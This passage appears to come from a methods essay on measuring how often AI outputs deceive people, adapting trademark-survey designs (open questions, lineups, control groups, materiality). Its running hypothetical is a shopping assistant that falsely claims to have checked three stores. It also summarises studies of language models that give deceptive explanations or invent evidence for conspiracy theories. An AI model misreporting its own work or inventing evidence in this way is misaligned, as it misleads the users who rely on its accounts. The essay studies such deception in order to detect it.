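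Researchers can show from the log alone that "I checked three stores" is literally false, but readers may also infer claims that the answer only implies. They might conclude that the assistant compared the same model in each store, that the quoted price includes delivery, or that the three stores were large and reputable. Researchers might not think to ask about any of these.

The main reason to begin with an open question, such as "What is the main message?", is that respondents can mention an implied claim that nobody had anticipated. But they also leave things out. Someone may believe that the assistant compared prices, yet mention only that the headphones looked good. Swann cites the consumer psychologist Jacob Jacoby, who argued that more than a century of research shows people can recognise more than they can recall.

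Closed questions, which offer a choice of answers, can pick up these unmentioned beliefs, but they can also create them. In a dispute over the video game *Donkey Kong*, a survey asked whether the makers of the *King Kong* films had approved the game. An appeal court said the question suggested its own answer. People with no opinion may also choose an answer at random, especially if they feel embarrassed to say they have none.

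Researchers therefore ask open questions first, then closed ones, and do not let people go back to change their answers. Each closed question should make the true belief as easy to choose as the false one and allow "don't know" as an answer. In their study of brand names, Isaacson and Botner told people not to guess, and showed some of them "yes" before "no" and others the reverse order.

A survey about deception also has to distinguish what people think a message claims from what they believe. A sceptical person in a false-advertising survey may correctly report that an advertisement promises the lowest price without believing it. That answer is evidence of the advertisement's meaning, but it does not show that the advertisement deceived that person. The lamp survey asked people who they thought put out the lamp, which is a question about belief. The headphones survey needs questions about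 both what the message claims and what people believe.

### A questionnaire for the shopping assistant

Respondents would first see the shopper's request and the assistant's whole answer, laid out as they would be in the app. The answer should stay on the screen, because a real shopper could reread it before buying. The instructions would ask people to read it as if they had made the request themselves, and tell them not to guess. They would then answer these questions, one screen at a time:

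1. What, if anything, does this answer tell you?
2. Does it tell you anything else? If so, what?
3. What, if anything, do you think the assistant did before it gave this answer?
4. Which of these comes closest to what you think? The assistant looked at the price in only one store; it looked at prices in more than one store; I don't know.
5. *For people who chose "more than one store":* How many stores' prices do you think it looked at? You can say that you don't know.
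6. Which of these comes closest to what you think? At least one other store is selling these headphones for less today; no other store is selling them for less today; I don't know.
7. *For people who gave an opinion about other stores:* What makes you think so?

The first two questions ask about the message, and the rest ask about the person's own beliefs. The third doesn't mention stores or prices, so someone who answers "it shopped around" has raised the comparison unprompted. The multiple-choice questions check for beliefs that people held but did not mention.

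Marshall's objection to the Union Carbide survey could apply here too. Someone who says the assistant looked at three stores "because it says so" may believe it or may just be repeating the sentence. Asking what they think the assistant did makes repetition less likely but cannot rule it out. An answer like "it says three, but I doubt it" should not count as a false belief, even though it includes the false number.

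The people who classify the open answers need rules for such cases before the survey begins. They would count "It compared prices for me" as a false belief about the search, because the log shows only one store, but not "It found a good price", because one store can have a good price. Two people should classify the answers separately, without knowing which version of the assistant's answer each respondent saw, and the researchers should publish how often the two disagreed.

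The researchers should also report beliefs about the search separately from beliefs about the price. If the assistant happened to find the lowest price, people can be right about the price but wrong about how the assistant found it.

### When people are wrong about the source

Sometimes an AI output does mislead people about whose words they are reading. A chatbot may invent an article and attribute it to a real newspaper, or add made-up sentences to a real article. In October 2024 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued the AI search company Perplexity, alleging among other things that it had attributed invented text to their publications. This claim is much closer to an ordinary trademark case, because the publishers are complaining that people will mistake someone else's words for theirs.

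Experts have used Eveready surveys in disputes over news sources. The National Law Review describes a case about a private website that used the name Voice of America. A notable share of respondents thought the US-funded broadcaster of that name ran the site or was connected with it. Partly because of the survey, the court permanently barred the site's owner from using the name.

When a chatbot has invented a newspaper article, researchers could show people its answer and ask, "Who do you think wrote the information in this answer?" If people name the newspaper "because it says so", that explanation is more informative than it was for the bulbs. The bulbs did come from a company called Ever-Ready, so people who repeated the name on the pack were not mistaken, but anyone who believes the newspaper wrote the invented article is wrong. Researchers could confirm that the article was invented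 by checking the newspaper's archive. The archive would have to include corrected and deleted articles, since the chatbot might have found a real one that is no longer online.

Readers might also think that the newspaper had approved the chatbot's answer or had an arrangement with the chatbot's maker. Eveready surveys have asked about such connections for years. The National Law Review describes a survey for Starbucks that asked whether the owner of a shop was "connected or affiliated with any other company". Researchers should keep these beliefs separate in an AI survey too, because a newspaper may have licensed its articles to the chatbot's maker, and a reader could then be right about the connection but wrong about who wrote the article.

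### Why researchers shouldn't ask, "Were you deceived?"

People who are still deceived by an AI system don't know it, so they can't report it when asked directly. In the Union Carbide case, for example, a witness from New Jersey, Mrs Lonczak, had bought Ever-Ready bulbs for her daughter's reading lamp. When they burned out, she tried to find an address for the "EVEREADY battery people" so that she could complain. According to Pell, the family noticed the difference between the names only later, while one of Union Carbide's lawyers was interviewing her, when her husband took an EVEREADY battery out of a flashlight and they compared it with the bulbs. If someone had asked Mrs Lonczak the day before the interview whether she was confused about who made the bulbs, she would presumably have said no.

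The same problem limits the survey of 220 people about ChatGPT in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*. "Banal deception" means false, inaccurate or misleading information that systems like ChatGPT produce in ordinary use, with or without any intent to mislead. Outdated information was among the types that people reported most often, perhaps partly because it is easy to catch, as when ChatGPT names last year's champion. The survey therefore cannot show how common deception is, or which kinds mislead the most people.

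The word "deceived" also reveals what the researchers are looking for. *Demand Effects in Likelihood of Confusion Surveys* describes how people use clues in a survey to work out its purpose and then give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone asked "Were you deceived?" about the headphones answer will probably reread the answer with suspicion, which few shoppers would do. They might say yes because the answer looks dubious, even if they never believed it.

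Asking people to predict other people's confusion is no better. In one lawsuit against Apple, an expert's survey asked whether the names were likely to cause confusion in the marketplace, a question Swann ridicules.

Direct questions are useful for finding out what people do after they discover a deception. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* also reports interviews with 12 people, which found that users become more cautious after encountering deceptive information but come to trust the technology more when they see advantages in using it. These findings would be useful to a developer deciding how to tell customers that the assistant had checked only one store.

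## Asking for a comparison: the Squirt format

Experts can test for confusion between two products that shoppers would see on the same shelf by showing people both and asking whether they come from the same company. This design is called the Squirt format, after a dispute over two soft drinks.

### Squirt and Quirst

SquirtCo had sold a grapefruit drink called Squirt for about forty years when Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst in 1978. Seven-Up said the name came from "quench thirst", but SquirtCo said it was an anagram of Squirt and sued. The appeal opinion in *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company Usa* (McMillian, 1980) describes two surveys that SquirtCo commissioned.

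In Chicago, where Quirst was not yet on sale, interviewers stopped women aged 25 and over outside department stores and played them radio advertisements for Squirt, Quirst, a disinfectant and a cheese. In Phoenix, where Quirst had been on sale for about six weeks, they played no advertisements and questioned women who had bought soft drinks that day. In both cities, they asked the women whether Squirt and Quirst were "put out by the same company or by different companies", and why they thought so.

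| Answer | Chicago (152 people) | Phoenix (476 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 51 (34%) | 110 (23%) |
| Different companies | 84 (55%) | 161 (34%) |
| Don't know | 17 (11%) | 205 (43%) |

Seven-Up argued that the lower figure in Phoenix showed Quirst acquiring an identity of its own. But among people who gave an opinion, 38% in Chicago and 41% in Phoenix said "same company". The cities differed mainly in how many people were willing to give an opinion. Hearing the advertisements may have made the Chicago women more willing to give one, though the two samples also differed in other ways.

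Seven-Up mainly objected that the question offered only two answers and so encouraged guessing. It also complained that the women only heard the names, whereas shoppers choose soft drinks by sight. The trial judge relied on the surveys anyway, but counted the Phoenix answers in an unusual way. The judge added 53 people who had said "different companies" but whose reasons sounded confused to the 61 who had said "same company" and given a confused reason, for a total of 114, or 24%. The appeal court upheld the ban on the name Quirst, but said it might well have decided differently if it had been judging the facts afresh.

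Seven-Up had also paid for a study of real purchases. According to Quimbee's *The Squirt Company v. The Seven-Up Company*, a summary of the trial decision, researchers at three grocery stores gave shoppers a 50-cent coupon for non-cola soft drinks. As shoppers who had used the coupon left the store, the researchers asked what brand they had bought and then looked at the drink. Of the 70 shoppers who said they had bought Squirt, 65 had Squirt, two had Sprite and three had Quirst. The judge therefore put the confusion at 4.3%. Seven-Up wanted to divide the three Quirst buyers by 175 shoppers instead, which would have made it 1.7%.

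This low figure is consistent with the surveys because it measures a different mistake. A shopper who knowingly bought Quirst, thinking the makers of Squirt had brought out a lemonade, would have answered "Quirst" and counted as correct. The store study did, however, record what people did with their own money, while the surveys asked a question that many of the women had probably never considered. An AI company could copy the store study by asking real users how many stores the shopping assistant checked, just after it answers them, and comparing their replies with the log.

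### The modern lineup

Experts now rarely name two brands and ask about them directly. In the usual version, which lawyers call a lineup, each respondent goes through these steps:

1. They look at one side's product on its own, as they might when shopping.
2. The product disappears, and they see a group of products that includes the other side's product and several decoys.
3. They say whether any of these comes from the same company as the first product, from a connected company, or from one that needed its approval. They can also answer "none" or "don't know".
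4. If they pick one, they explain why.

This order imitates a shopper who notices one brand and then comes across the other soon afterwards. IMS Legal's *Measuring Likelihood of Confusion* (2026), an article by a firm that sells such surveys, describes a survey about Crystal Head vodka and KAH tequila, which both came in skull-shaped bottles. The survey tested tequila drinkers with real bottles to mimic a shop where someone sees the vodka and then finds KAH among other tequilas. The decoys make the survey's purpose less obvious and help to measure guessing.

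A lineup can still push people toward an answer. In 2025 the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which hears disputes over US trademark registrations, considered a lineup survey that the owner of Buffalo Trace bourbon had commissioned against a rival brand, Buffalo City. According to Marks IP Law's *"Squirt-style lineup" survey*, the expert surveyed 401 spirits buyers and reported net confusion of 30.5%.

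The Board gave this result little weight, as TTABlog's *Is BUFFALO CITY for Alcoholic Beverages Confusable with BUFFALO TRACE for Bourbon?* (2025) explains. The survey asked whether "any of these brands" came from the same company as the brand people had seen first, without saying that the answer might be none. The Board thought this encouraged people to say yes and made the task a "best-fit" exercise, in which they looked for the closest match. It also saw some merit in the argument that the survey showed only that one buffalo brand reminds people of another. The Board still found confusion likely, based on the other evidence.

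Police lineups have the same weakness. Witnesses tend to pick whoever looks most like the offender, even if the offender isn't there. They make fewer false identifications when they see the people one at a time and compare each with their memory. Some trademark experts have borrowed this method. In a 1993 case about barbecue sauce, the court accepted the result of a survey in which respondents looked at a shelf of ten products and then judged five others one by one.

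### Whether the products really meet

Courts are most willing to accept a Squirt survey when buyers would come across both products close together. Henn (2019), in *Likelihood of Confusion Surveys*, treats it as obvious that trademarks cannot confuse many people if those people have no real opportunity to compare them. If the market offers no such opportunity, the survey itself may create the confusion it measures.

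In one lawsuit, 35% of respondents thought that Workforce socks and Workforce jeans came from the same company. But the socks were sold mainly at Sears and the jeans at The Gap, and few people knew either brand. The Gap's expert, Hans Zeisel, studied how many people knew the names and how likely they were to come across both products, and estimated that the real likelihood of confusion was below 1%.

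The owner of Buffalo Trace had a similar experience when it sued the makers of 1000 Stories, a zinfandel that is aged in bourbon barrels and has a buffalo on its label. A federal court decided the case in 2017. The owner's expert showed people the bourbon, then took them to another room and showed them a row of zinfandels, and found 46% confusion. The winery's expert showed people both bottles among others that a shopper might see in a store, then asked an open question about who put out the wine. That survey found no confusion, and the court preferred it because the display was closer to real shopping. The experts also asked different questions, so the artificial pairing may not explain the whole gap.

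Online shopping brings more products together. Henn suggests that one sign that shoppers really do see two brands together is that both appear on the first page of results for a common search for that type of product.

### Letting people say how sure they are

Even with a realistic comparison, a survey may ask people something they can't know. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Trademark Surveys* (2023), Barton Beebe, Roy Germano, Christopher Sprigman and Joel Steckel imagine a survey that shows Ajax cleanser beside an unreleased product called Ajar. Nobody could know who makes Ajar, so most people ought to answer "don't know". In practice few do, and some guess. English courts object to questions that lead people "into a field of speculation upon which that person would never have embarked".

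The same researchers tested how much uncertainty a Squirt survey hides. Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*, showed 201 people pictures of two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, which both had a pair of lips on the label. They asked 102 of these people the standard question, with a "don't know" option, and then asked those with an opinion how likely it was to be right. The published percentages work out to these numbers of people:

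| Answer | Total | Very likely or definitely | Somewhat likely | Just guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | 25 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Different companies | 68 | 35 | 24 | 9 |
| Don't know | 9 | – | – | – |

A conventional survey would have counted 24.5% of respondents as confused, which is usually enough to help a plaintiff. Only 15.7% were confused and fairly sure of their answer, and two people, or 2%, chose "definitely".

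Beebe and colleagues argue that courts should count only the answers "very likely" and "definitely". They point out that weak beliefs are less likely to affect what people buy, and that market researchers often count only the top one or two points of a scale when predicting purchases. They also argue that a plaintiff has to prove that confusion is more likely than not, and that only these two answers express that much confidence. This last argument seems mistaken to me, because the standard of proof concerns how sure the judge must be that enough buyers are confused, not how sure each confused buyer must be.

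The table also gives some support to the ordinary forced choice. Only two of the 25 people who answered "same company" said they were guessing, and most of the people who guessed said "different companies". The confused respondents were, if anything, surer of their answers, with 64% choosing one of the top two levels, against 51% of those who said "different companies". With so few people, these differences could be chance, but they aren't evidence that guessing produced most of the confusion. The 15.7% is also hard to compare with the 20 to 25% that courts typically look for, because that range comes from surveys that also counted weak beliefs.

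The other 99 people answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely same company" to "definitely different companies". Of these, 35.4% leaned toward "same company" and 19.2% were fairly sure of it. The 35.4% is higher than the 24.5% from the forced choice, though the difference was not statistically significant. So graded answers don't always make confusion look rarer, and an expert who reported only one point on the scale could choose a figure as low as 3% or as high as 35%.

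Open questions have this problem too. When Beebe and colleagues repeated an Eveready survey about a wine called Winebud, 183 of 1,034 people connected it with the brewer of Budweiser. But 81 of the 183 said they were guessing, and only 38 were fairly sure. A much smaller share of the confused respondents were confident than in the vodka comparison.

People also act on beliefs they are unsure of, which is probably the best reason to keep the forced choice. An unsure shopper still has to buy one bottle or the other. Someone using the shopping assistant can act on a weak belief even more easily, because they only have to stop looking. They may not check another store even if they think it only "somewhat likely" that the assistant compared three prices.

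Researchers can keep the forced choice and add a question about certainty, as Beebe and colleagues did. In the headphones questionnaire, anyone who says the assistant looked at prices in more than one store would then choose among "just guessing", "somewhat likely", "very likely" and "definitely". The researchers should publish how many people chose each level, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser standard.

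### Matching the answer to a log

A lineup for AI outputs could use logs instead of bottles. People would read the assistant's answer and then decide which of several possible logs fit it. Raw logs are hard to read, so the researchers would describe each one in a plain sentence:

- **Log A:** It opened one store's page and found one price.
- **Log B:** It opened three stores' pages and found a price on each.
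- **Log C:** It opened three stores' pages but found a price on only one.
- **Log D:** It opened no store's page and took the price from an old review.

Respondents would see the logs one at a time, in random order, and say whether each fits what the assistant told them or answer "don't know". The instructions would say that any number of the logs, including none, might fit.

The scoring is nearly the reverse of that in a trademark lineup, where picking the disputed product counts as confusion. Here the warning sign is that people reject the true log and accept a false one. For the original answer, "I checked three stores and this is today's lowest price", the true log is A, and nearly everyone should reject it. Running a survey would be a lot of work just to confirm that the sentence is false.

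The method is more useful for the literally true version, "I looked at three stores, and this is the lowest price I found", when the assistant got a price from only one. The true log is now C. Readers who accept both B and C have noticed that the sentence leaves the number of prices open, while readers who accept B but reject C have taken it to mean that the assistant compared three prices. A developer could test several drafts of the sentence this way and keep the one for which the most people accept the true log.

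The survey also has to ask what people think the assistant did and how sure they are, because a sceptic might say that only B fits and still suspect that the assistant did A.

Showing people the logs also reveals what the survey is about. Someone who had never wondered where the prices came from now sees four descriptions that differ mainly in stores and prices. They may become suspicious and choose C, or look for the best fit and choose B. Either way, they are no longer answering as an ordinary reader would, so the researchers should ask their open questions before showing the logs, or ask different people.

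### When AI users really do compare

Most people who use a shopping assistant never see its log, but they do make other comparisons.

Some assistants show links to sources beside their answers. A survey can reproduce the screen with working links, let people choose whether to open them, and then ask what they believe. If the survey made everyone read the source next to the answer, it would test how well people spot discrepancies between the two. It would probably also underestimate how many are misled in practice, since many users won't open the link.

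A sponsored result with a faint label may look independent when it appears among unsponsored ones. Researchers could show respondents the whole screen and ask, for each product in turn, whether a company paid for it to appear there, with "don't know" as an option. They could then check the answers against the developer's advertising records.

People may also put the same question to two assistants. If both give the same price for the headphones, a user might think the second has independently confirmed the first, when both took the price from the same store's page. A survey that showed only one answer could not detect this mistake. The researchers would show both answers and ask where people think each assistant got its price. If the assistants' names or designs are similar, they could also ask the original Squirt question, which is whether the two come from the same company.

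### Choosing between a comparison and an open question

The trademark cases suggest that researchers should use a comparison in an AI survey if ordinary users see both things together, or see one while they still remember the other, and if the possible mistake is about how the two are related. Otherwise, they should show the output alone and ask open questions.

The claim about three stores therefore calls for an open question. The log lineup can help show what the wording implies, but the share of people who fail it is not the share the assistant deceives. A comparison is better for a sponsored product in a list of results, because users see it next to other products.

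A developer can often check how common a comparison is from its own usage records. If only 5% of users open a source, the results of a survey in which everyone reads the source apply to at most that 5%. When the records are inconclusive, the researchers can test each format on a separate group. If the share of people misled is much higher with the comparison than with the open question, they should report both figures and find out how often users see the compared items together before relying on the higher one.

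## Control groups: separating deception from noise

Suppose 300 people take the headphones survey, and 126 of them (42%) wrongly believe that the assistant checked at least three stores. Some of those people would have believed this whatever the answer said, so the 42% figure overstates how many readers the answer misled.

Some respondents may assume that shopping assistants always compare prices, and others may be guessing. Trademark surveys pick up the same kinds of noise. IMS's *Controls in Litigation Surveys* gives the example of people who see an athletic shoe and say "Nike" because they know Nike makes athletic shoes. *Control Foundations*, a chapter by Diamond, mentions consumers who think one company makes all vodka or all tomato sauce. They would say that any two vodkas came from the same company, whatever was on the labels.

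Noise can account for much of a raw confusion rate. Diamond and colleagues cite a 2009 trademark case, *CytoSport v. Vital Pharmaceuticals*, in which 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group gave a confused answer. Subtracting the control rate leaves a net rate of 25.4%, less than half the raw rate. Telling people to answer "based on the commercial you just saw" removes only part of the noise, because people often can't tell where an impression came from.

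### What random assignment does

The remedy is to split the respondents at random into a test group, which sees the disputed answer, and a control group, which sees a version without the suspect feature. Both groups answer the same questions. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of guessers, inattentive people and people who assume shopping assistants are thorough into each group. If 40% of the test group and 8% of the control group hold the false belief, to use the guide's example, the feature probably caused the difference.

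The control group also helps with leading questions, since both groups answer them, but only if the questions bias both groups' answers equally. In the headphones survey, test readers who look back for a number can copy "three" from the screen, while control readers find nothing to copy, so the survey still needs its open questions.

To score both groups fairly, the researchers count everyone who believes that the assistant checked at least three stores. If they counted only the answer "three", a control reader who said "ten" or "the whole internet" would not count as mistaken, and the control figure would be too low.

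Random assignment differs from random selection. A survey firm can recruit shoppers in a mall, who do not represent the country, and still assign them to groups at random. The comparison is then sound for those shoppers, although the result may not hold for other people.

Several courts have discounted or excluded surveys that lacked a control group. One exception is a survey that finds very little deception. If only 3% of the test group hold the false belief, no control could raise the net figure above 3%.

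### Calculating the net misled share

Suppose another 300 people see the headphones and the price without the claim about three stores, and 45 of them (15%) still believe that the assistant checked at least three. The net misled share is 42% − 15%, or 27 percentage points. A different 600 people would give a slightly different result, so the researchers need a margin of error.

They can work it out in four steps:

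1. Score each reader 1 for holding the false belief and 0 for not holding it. If the true share is *p*, the average score is *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).
2. Averaging over *n* independent readers divides the variance by *n*. The variance of the test share is 0.42 × 0.58 / 300 = 0.000812, and that of the control share is 0.15 × 0.85 / 300 = 0.000425.
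3. Chance errors in either group can move the difference between them, so the two variances add up, to 0.001237. The square root is the standard error, 0.035, or about 3.5 points.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 6.9 points. The net misled share is therefore probably between 20% and 34%.

The margin for the raw 42% would be only about 5.6 points. Subtracting the control group's rate removes a bias but adds that group's sampling error. Halving the margin on the difference would take four times as many readers, or 1,200 in each group. The interval covers only the chance involved in sampling readers. Measuring differences between one answer and the next would require a sample of the assistant's outputs.

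The 27% is also the number of readers the claim misled minus the number it put off, as a share of all readers. The claim about three stores may persuade some people that the search was wide, but it may make others suspicious who would otherwise have assumed a wide search. If it put off 5% of readers in this way, it must have misled 32%. The survey cannot measure how many people it put off, because nobody can read both versions without the first affecting how they read the second. Apart from sampling error, the figures establish only that the claim misled between 27% and 42% of readers. It would be 42% if everyone who believed in a wide search without the claim stopped believing in it on reading the claim, which is very unlikely.

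### How a bad control distorts the result

Under Diamond and colleagues' rule, the control should share as many characteristics as possible with the test version, except the one whose influence the survey measures. Researchers can break this rule by removing too little or changing too much.

If the control still contains part of the misleading message, the net figure comes out too low. Suppose the researchers delete "I checked three stores" but leave "this is today's lowest price". Readers may reasonably infer from the remaining claim that the assistant compared prices. If 33% of them believe that it checked at least three stores, the net misled share falls from 27% to 9%, even though the original answer is just as misleading.

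The Federal Trade Commission argued that Stouffer's advertisements for Lean Cuisine frozen meals, which said the meals had less than one gram of sodium, falsely implied that they were low in sodium. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes how Stouffer defended itself with a survey that used a "cleansed" version of the advertisement as its control. The judge found that even this version was likely to suggest low sodium, partly because it was still about sensible, healthy eating, and called it "a control that assured the outcome".

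The opposite mistake is to change other things along with the disputed feature. Suppose the control omits the claim about three stores but adds, "Prices vary a lot, so shop around." If only 5% of its readers believe the search was wide, the net figure rises to 37%, but some of that difference comes from the added warning. A control that looks unfinished or unattractive can also distort the result, because readers may take it less seriously. In a dispute over the name of a football team, a court recognised that "Baltimore Horses" was a less attractive name than "Baltimore Colts", and so a doubtful control.

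Even a well-designed control can lead to an underestimate of deception if respondents have seen the claim before. When the Commission challenged advertisements for Kraft Singles, the campaign had reached 95% of the US population an average of nine times in one year. Between 47% and 74% of people who saw the challenged advertisements gave the answers at issue, against 0% to 30% of those who saw a different advertisement for the same cheese. Some of the control group may have picked up the claim from the earlier campaign, so Andrews and Maronick describe the net result as a minimum. Regular users of the shopping assistant could likewise have read "I checked three stores" many times before the survey, so some people in the control group would believe it too.

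Researchers sometimes use a control question instead of a control group. The Commission's own survey in the Stouffer case had no control advertisement, but it asked about sugar as well as sodium, to see how many people would say yes whatever they were asked about. The Commission accepted the survey, partly because other evidence showed that consumers thought Lean Cuisine was high in sodium. Prior beliefs could therefore hardly explain why 43% to 60% of respondents said, in response to an open question, that the advertisements described the meals as low in sodium.

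The headphones survey could ask, as a control question, whether the assistant had looked up the warranty, which its answer doesn't mention. This would help measure how many respondents agree carelessly, but not how many already assume that assistants compare prices. That assumption probably causes much of the noise in a survey about AI, so a control question can't replace the control group.

### "Compared to what?"

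Before choosing a control, researchers need to answer the question in the title of Craswell's (1997) article on control advertisements, *Compared to What?* An AI answer can be compared with at least four plausible alternatives, and each produces a different net figure from the same 42%. The control percentages in this table are invented.

| Control | What the control group sees | False belief in the control group | Net figure | Question it answers |
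|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim deleted | The headphones and their price | 15% | 27 points | How much does the claim add to what people would assume anyway? |
| Claim corrected | "I checked one store, and others may charge less." | 4% | 38 points | How many fewer people would an accurate answer mislead? |
| Disclosure added | The original answer, with a note that price comparisons may be incomplete | 36% | 6 points | How much does the note help? |
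| No answer | Only the shopper's request | 20% | 22 points | How does the whole answer change what people expected? |

Deleting the claim is the best way to find out its effect. This is easy here because only one sentence makes the claim, but in some advertisements almost everything conveys it. The Commission objected that advertisements for a cream called Aspercreme implied that it contained aspirin, and cutting the name would have left little of the advertisement. A long AI answer that sounds thorough in every paragraph would present the same difficulty. Editing the original answer by hand keeps more of it constant than asking the model to write a new one without the claim, which may also differ in length, tone or facts.

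Deletion also subtracts everyone who was already mistaken, even if an honest answer would have corrected them. In the table, 15% of readers believe the assistant searched widely when the answer doesn't mention the search's extent, but only 4% do when it says that the assistant checked one store. The omission therefore accounts for the false belief of 11% of readers. Comparison with a corrected version matters most when an output misleads by omission, because there is no false sentence to delete. The mortgage study that Klass described similarly compared an existing disclosure form with a clearer one.

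The corrected version is also an imperfect control, because readers may overlook the correction. Andrews and Maronick warn that a corrected advertisement may not work. If the correction fails, the control figure stays high and the original looks less misleading than it is.

A disclosure control is the easiest to misread. The 6 points in the table mean that the note kept few people from being misled, but the original answer may have misled many more. Diamond and colleagues cite a false-advertising case in which the court held that a disclaimer was an inadequate substitute for a proper control. A developer deciding whether to put a note under every answer should still run this comparison, because it measures the note's effect.

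A control group that sees no answer works better for questions about the world than for questions about the assistant. Researchers can ask anyone whether another store sells the headphones for less. But people who have seen no answer can only say what they would expect an assistant to do, which is a slightly different question from the one the test group answers.

To measure how misleading the original answer is, researchers should compare it with both a version that deletes the claim and a version that corrects it. The first comparison measures how many false beliefs the claim adds, and the second measures how many a more honest answer would have prevented.

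### Experiments that compare one AI message with another

Published experiments on AI and belief have used several of these comparisons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the news-headline part of the GPT-3 experiment mentioned in the background section. In that part, 589 people rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after the AI's feedback, giving 11,780 observations.

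The researchers randomly assigned people to see either a bare label, such as "This is false", or the same label followed by GPT-3's explanation. Everyone received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, which labeled a true headline false or a false one true. The bare label works as a deletion control because it gives the verdict without the explanation.

Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than deceptive labels did, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more. Those differences can be attributed to the explanations, but the study doesn't show how many people the explanations misled. An average of 0.32 could come from about a third of people moving one point or from a few people moving much further.

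The labels themselves had larger effects, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.72. These figures apparently compare deceptive labels with honest ones. If so, they combine the harm from wrong labels with the help from right ones, as the 38 points in the headphones table do.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations moved people's ratings further than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it does not show that deception is inherently more persuasive. If people's initial ratings were mostly sensible, deceptive explanations had more room to move them. For example, someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only one point after an honest explanation, but up by three after a deceptive one.

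The researchers also selected the explanations. They had GPT-3 write several for each headline, ranked them automatically and checked them by hand, because they wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-3 misled people in ordinary use.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compares arguments for and against the same belief. It is the latest version of the conspiracy study mentioned earlier and covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans. In the first, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) after arguments for the theory and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) after arguments against it.

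None of the experiments had a group without a persuasive conversation. The researchers left it out because earlier experiments with the same method had found almost no change in people who talked with the AI about something unrelated. That was reasonable for such large effects, and random assignment still supports the total gap of 25.7 points between the two groups. But splitting the gap into a 13.6-point rise and a 12.1-point fall assumes that belief would not have changed without persuasion. If answering twice had raised everyone's rating by one point, the true effects would be 12.6 points for the theory and 13.1 against it. The model would then have been slightly better at debunking, though the difference would still be too small to mean much.

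The next two experiments come closer to measuring the added effect of false statements. When standard GPT-4o argued for the theory with permission to invent evidence, belief rose by 11.9 points. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points (2.51 to 6.58). The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, while the AI still wrote an average of about 1,250 words per conversation.

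We can't attribute the whole drop of about 7 points to the missing falsehoods, because under the stricter instruction the model also failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations and often argued against it instead. In the remaining conversations, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, so mostly accurate claims could still mislead people. The two experiments also used separately recruited participants, whose average ages were 59 and 48. A stronger test would randomly assign people from one sample to the two instructions.

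The fourth experiment did assign people at random to different models, so differences in belief can be attributed to the model they talked with. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14.0 points. An AI company could use the same design to find out which of two versions of its shopping assistant misleads more people, but the result wouldn't show which sentence is responsible.

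### An unrelated chat as the control, and deliberation as the standard

The headphones survey can check beliefs against a log, but many questions people discuss with AI have no such record. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI's influence on political views by comparing it with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The proposal treats this as a legitimate way for opinions to change, so that people can agree on a standard for AI without agreeing on which policies are right.

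The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, and randomly assigned 4,088 people to talk with one of six models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The travel group was a useful control because many proposals concerned chatbots, and simply using one could change someone's opinion of them.

Among people who discussed the proposals, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no clear sign of this. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the proposals caused the match, and not just using a chatbot or thinking about the issue alone. They are probably right, but they report a separate test for each group. The travel group was only a third as large, so a real match there would have been harder to detect. Testing the difference between the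 groups directly would be more convincing.

The researchers did compare another result with the travel group, which served as the control. The deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together, but opinions spread further apart after the AI conversations. This increase was statistically significant when the researchers compared answers before and after the conversations (*p* < 0.01), but not when they compared it with the travel group (*p* = 0.07). Without the control group, they would have had much stronger grounds for attributing the increase to the AI.

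Even a close match with the polls would not show that a model was honest, because the model could move average opinion in the same direction by inventing statistics. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results do not prove a similar process. A mismatch would not prove deception either, since the model might know something the briefing materials left out. Polls can also go out of date, so the researchers excluded issues such as immigration, on which the relevant information had changed.

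Deliberative polls are therefore better for deciding which conversations to investigate than for measuring deception. If an assistant moved opinion sharply away from a poll's result, researchers could check the factual claims in its answers. They could then run a survey in which the control group saw the answers without those claims, and find out how many people had believed the false ones.

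## Materiality: whether the false belief affects a decision

A false belief is material if it is likely to affect a decision. The net misled share counts every reader with a false belief equally. One reader may believe a shopping assistant's false claim to have checked three stores and stop looking for a better price on headphones. Another may believe the same claim but have already decided to buy them. Researchers can't distinguish these two readers with a survey that measures only beliefs.

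### The Federal Trade Commission's definition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US law against deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) says that a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or what they do with it.

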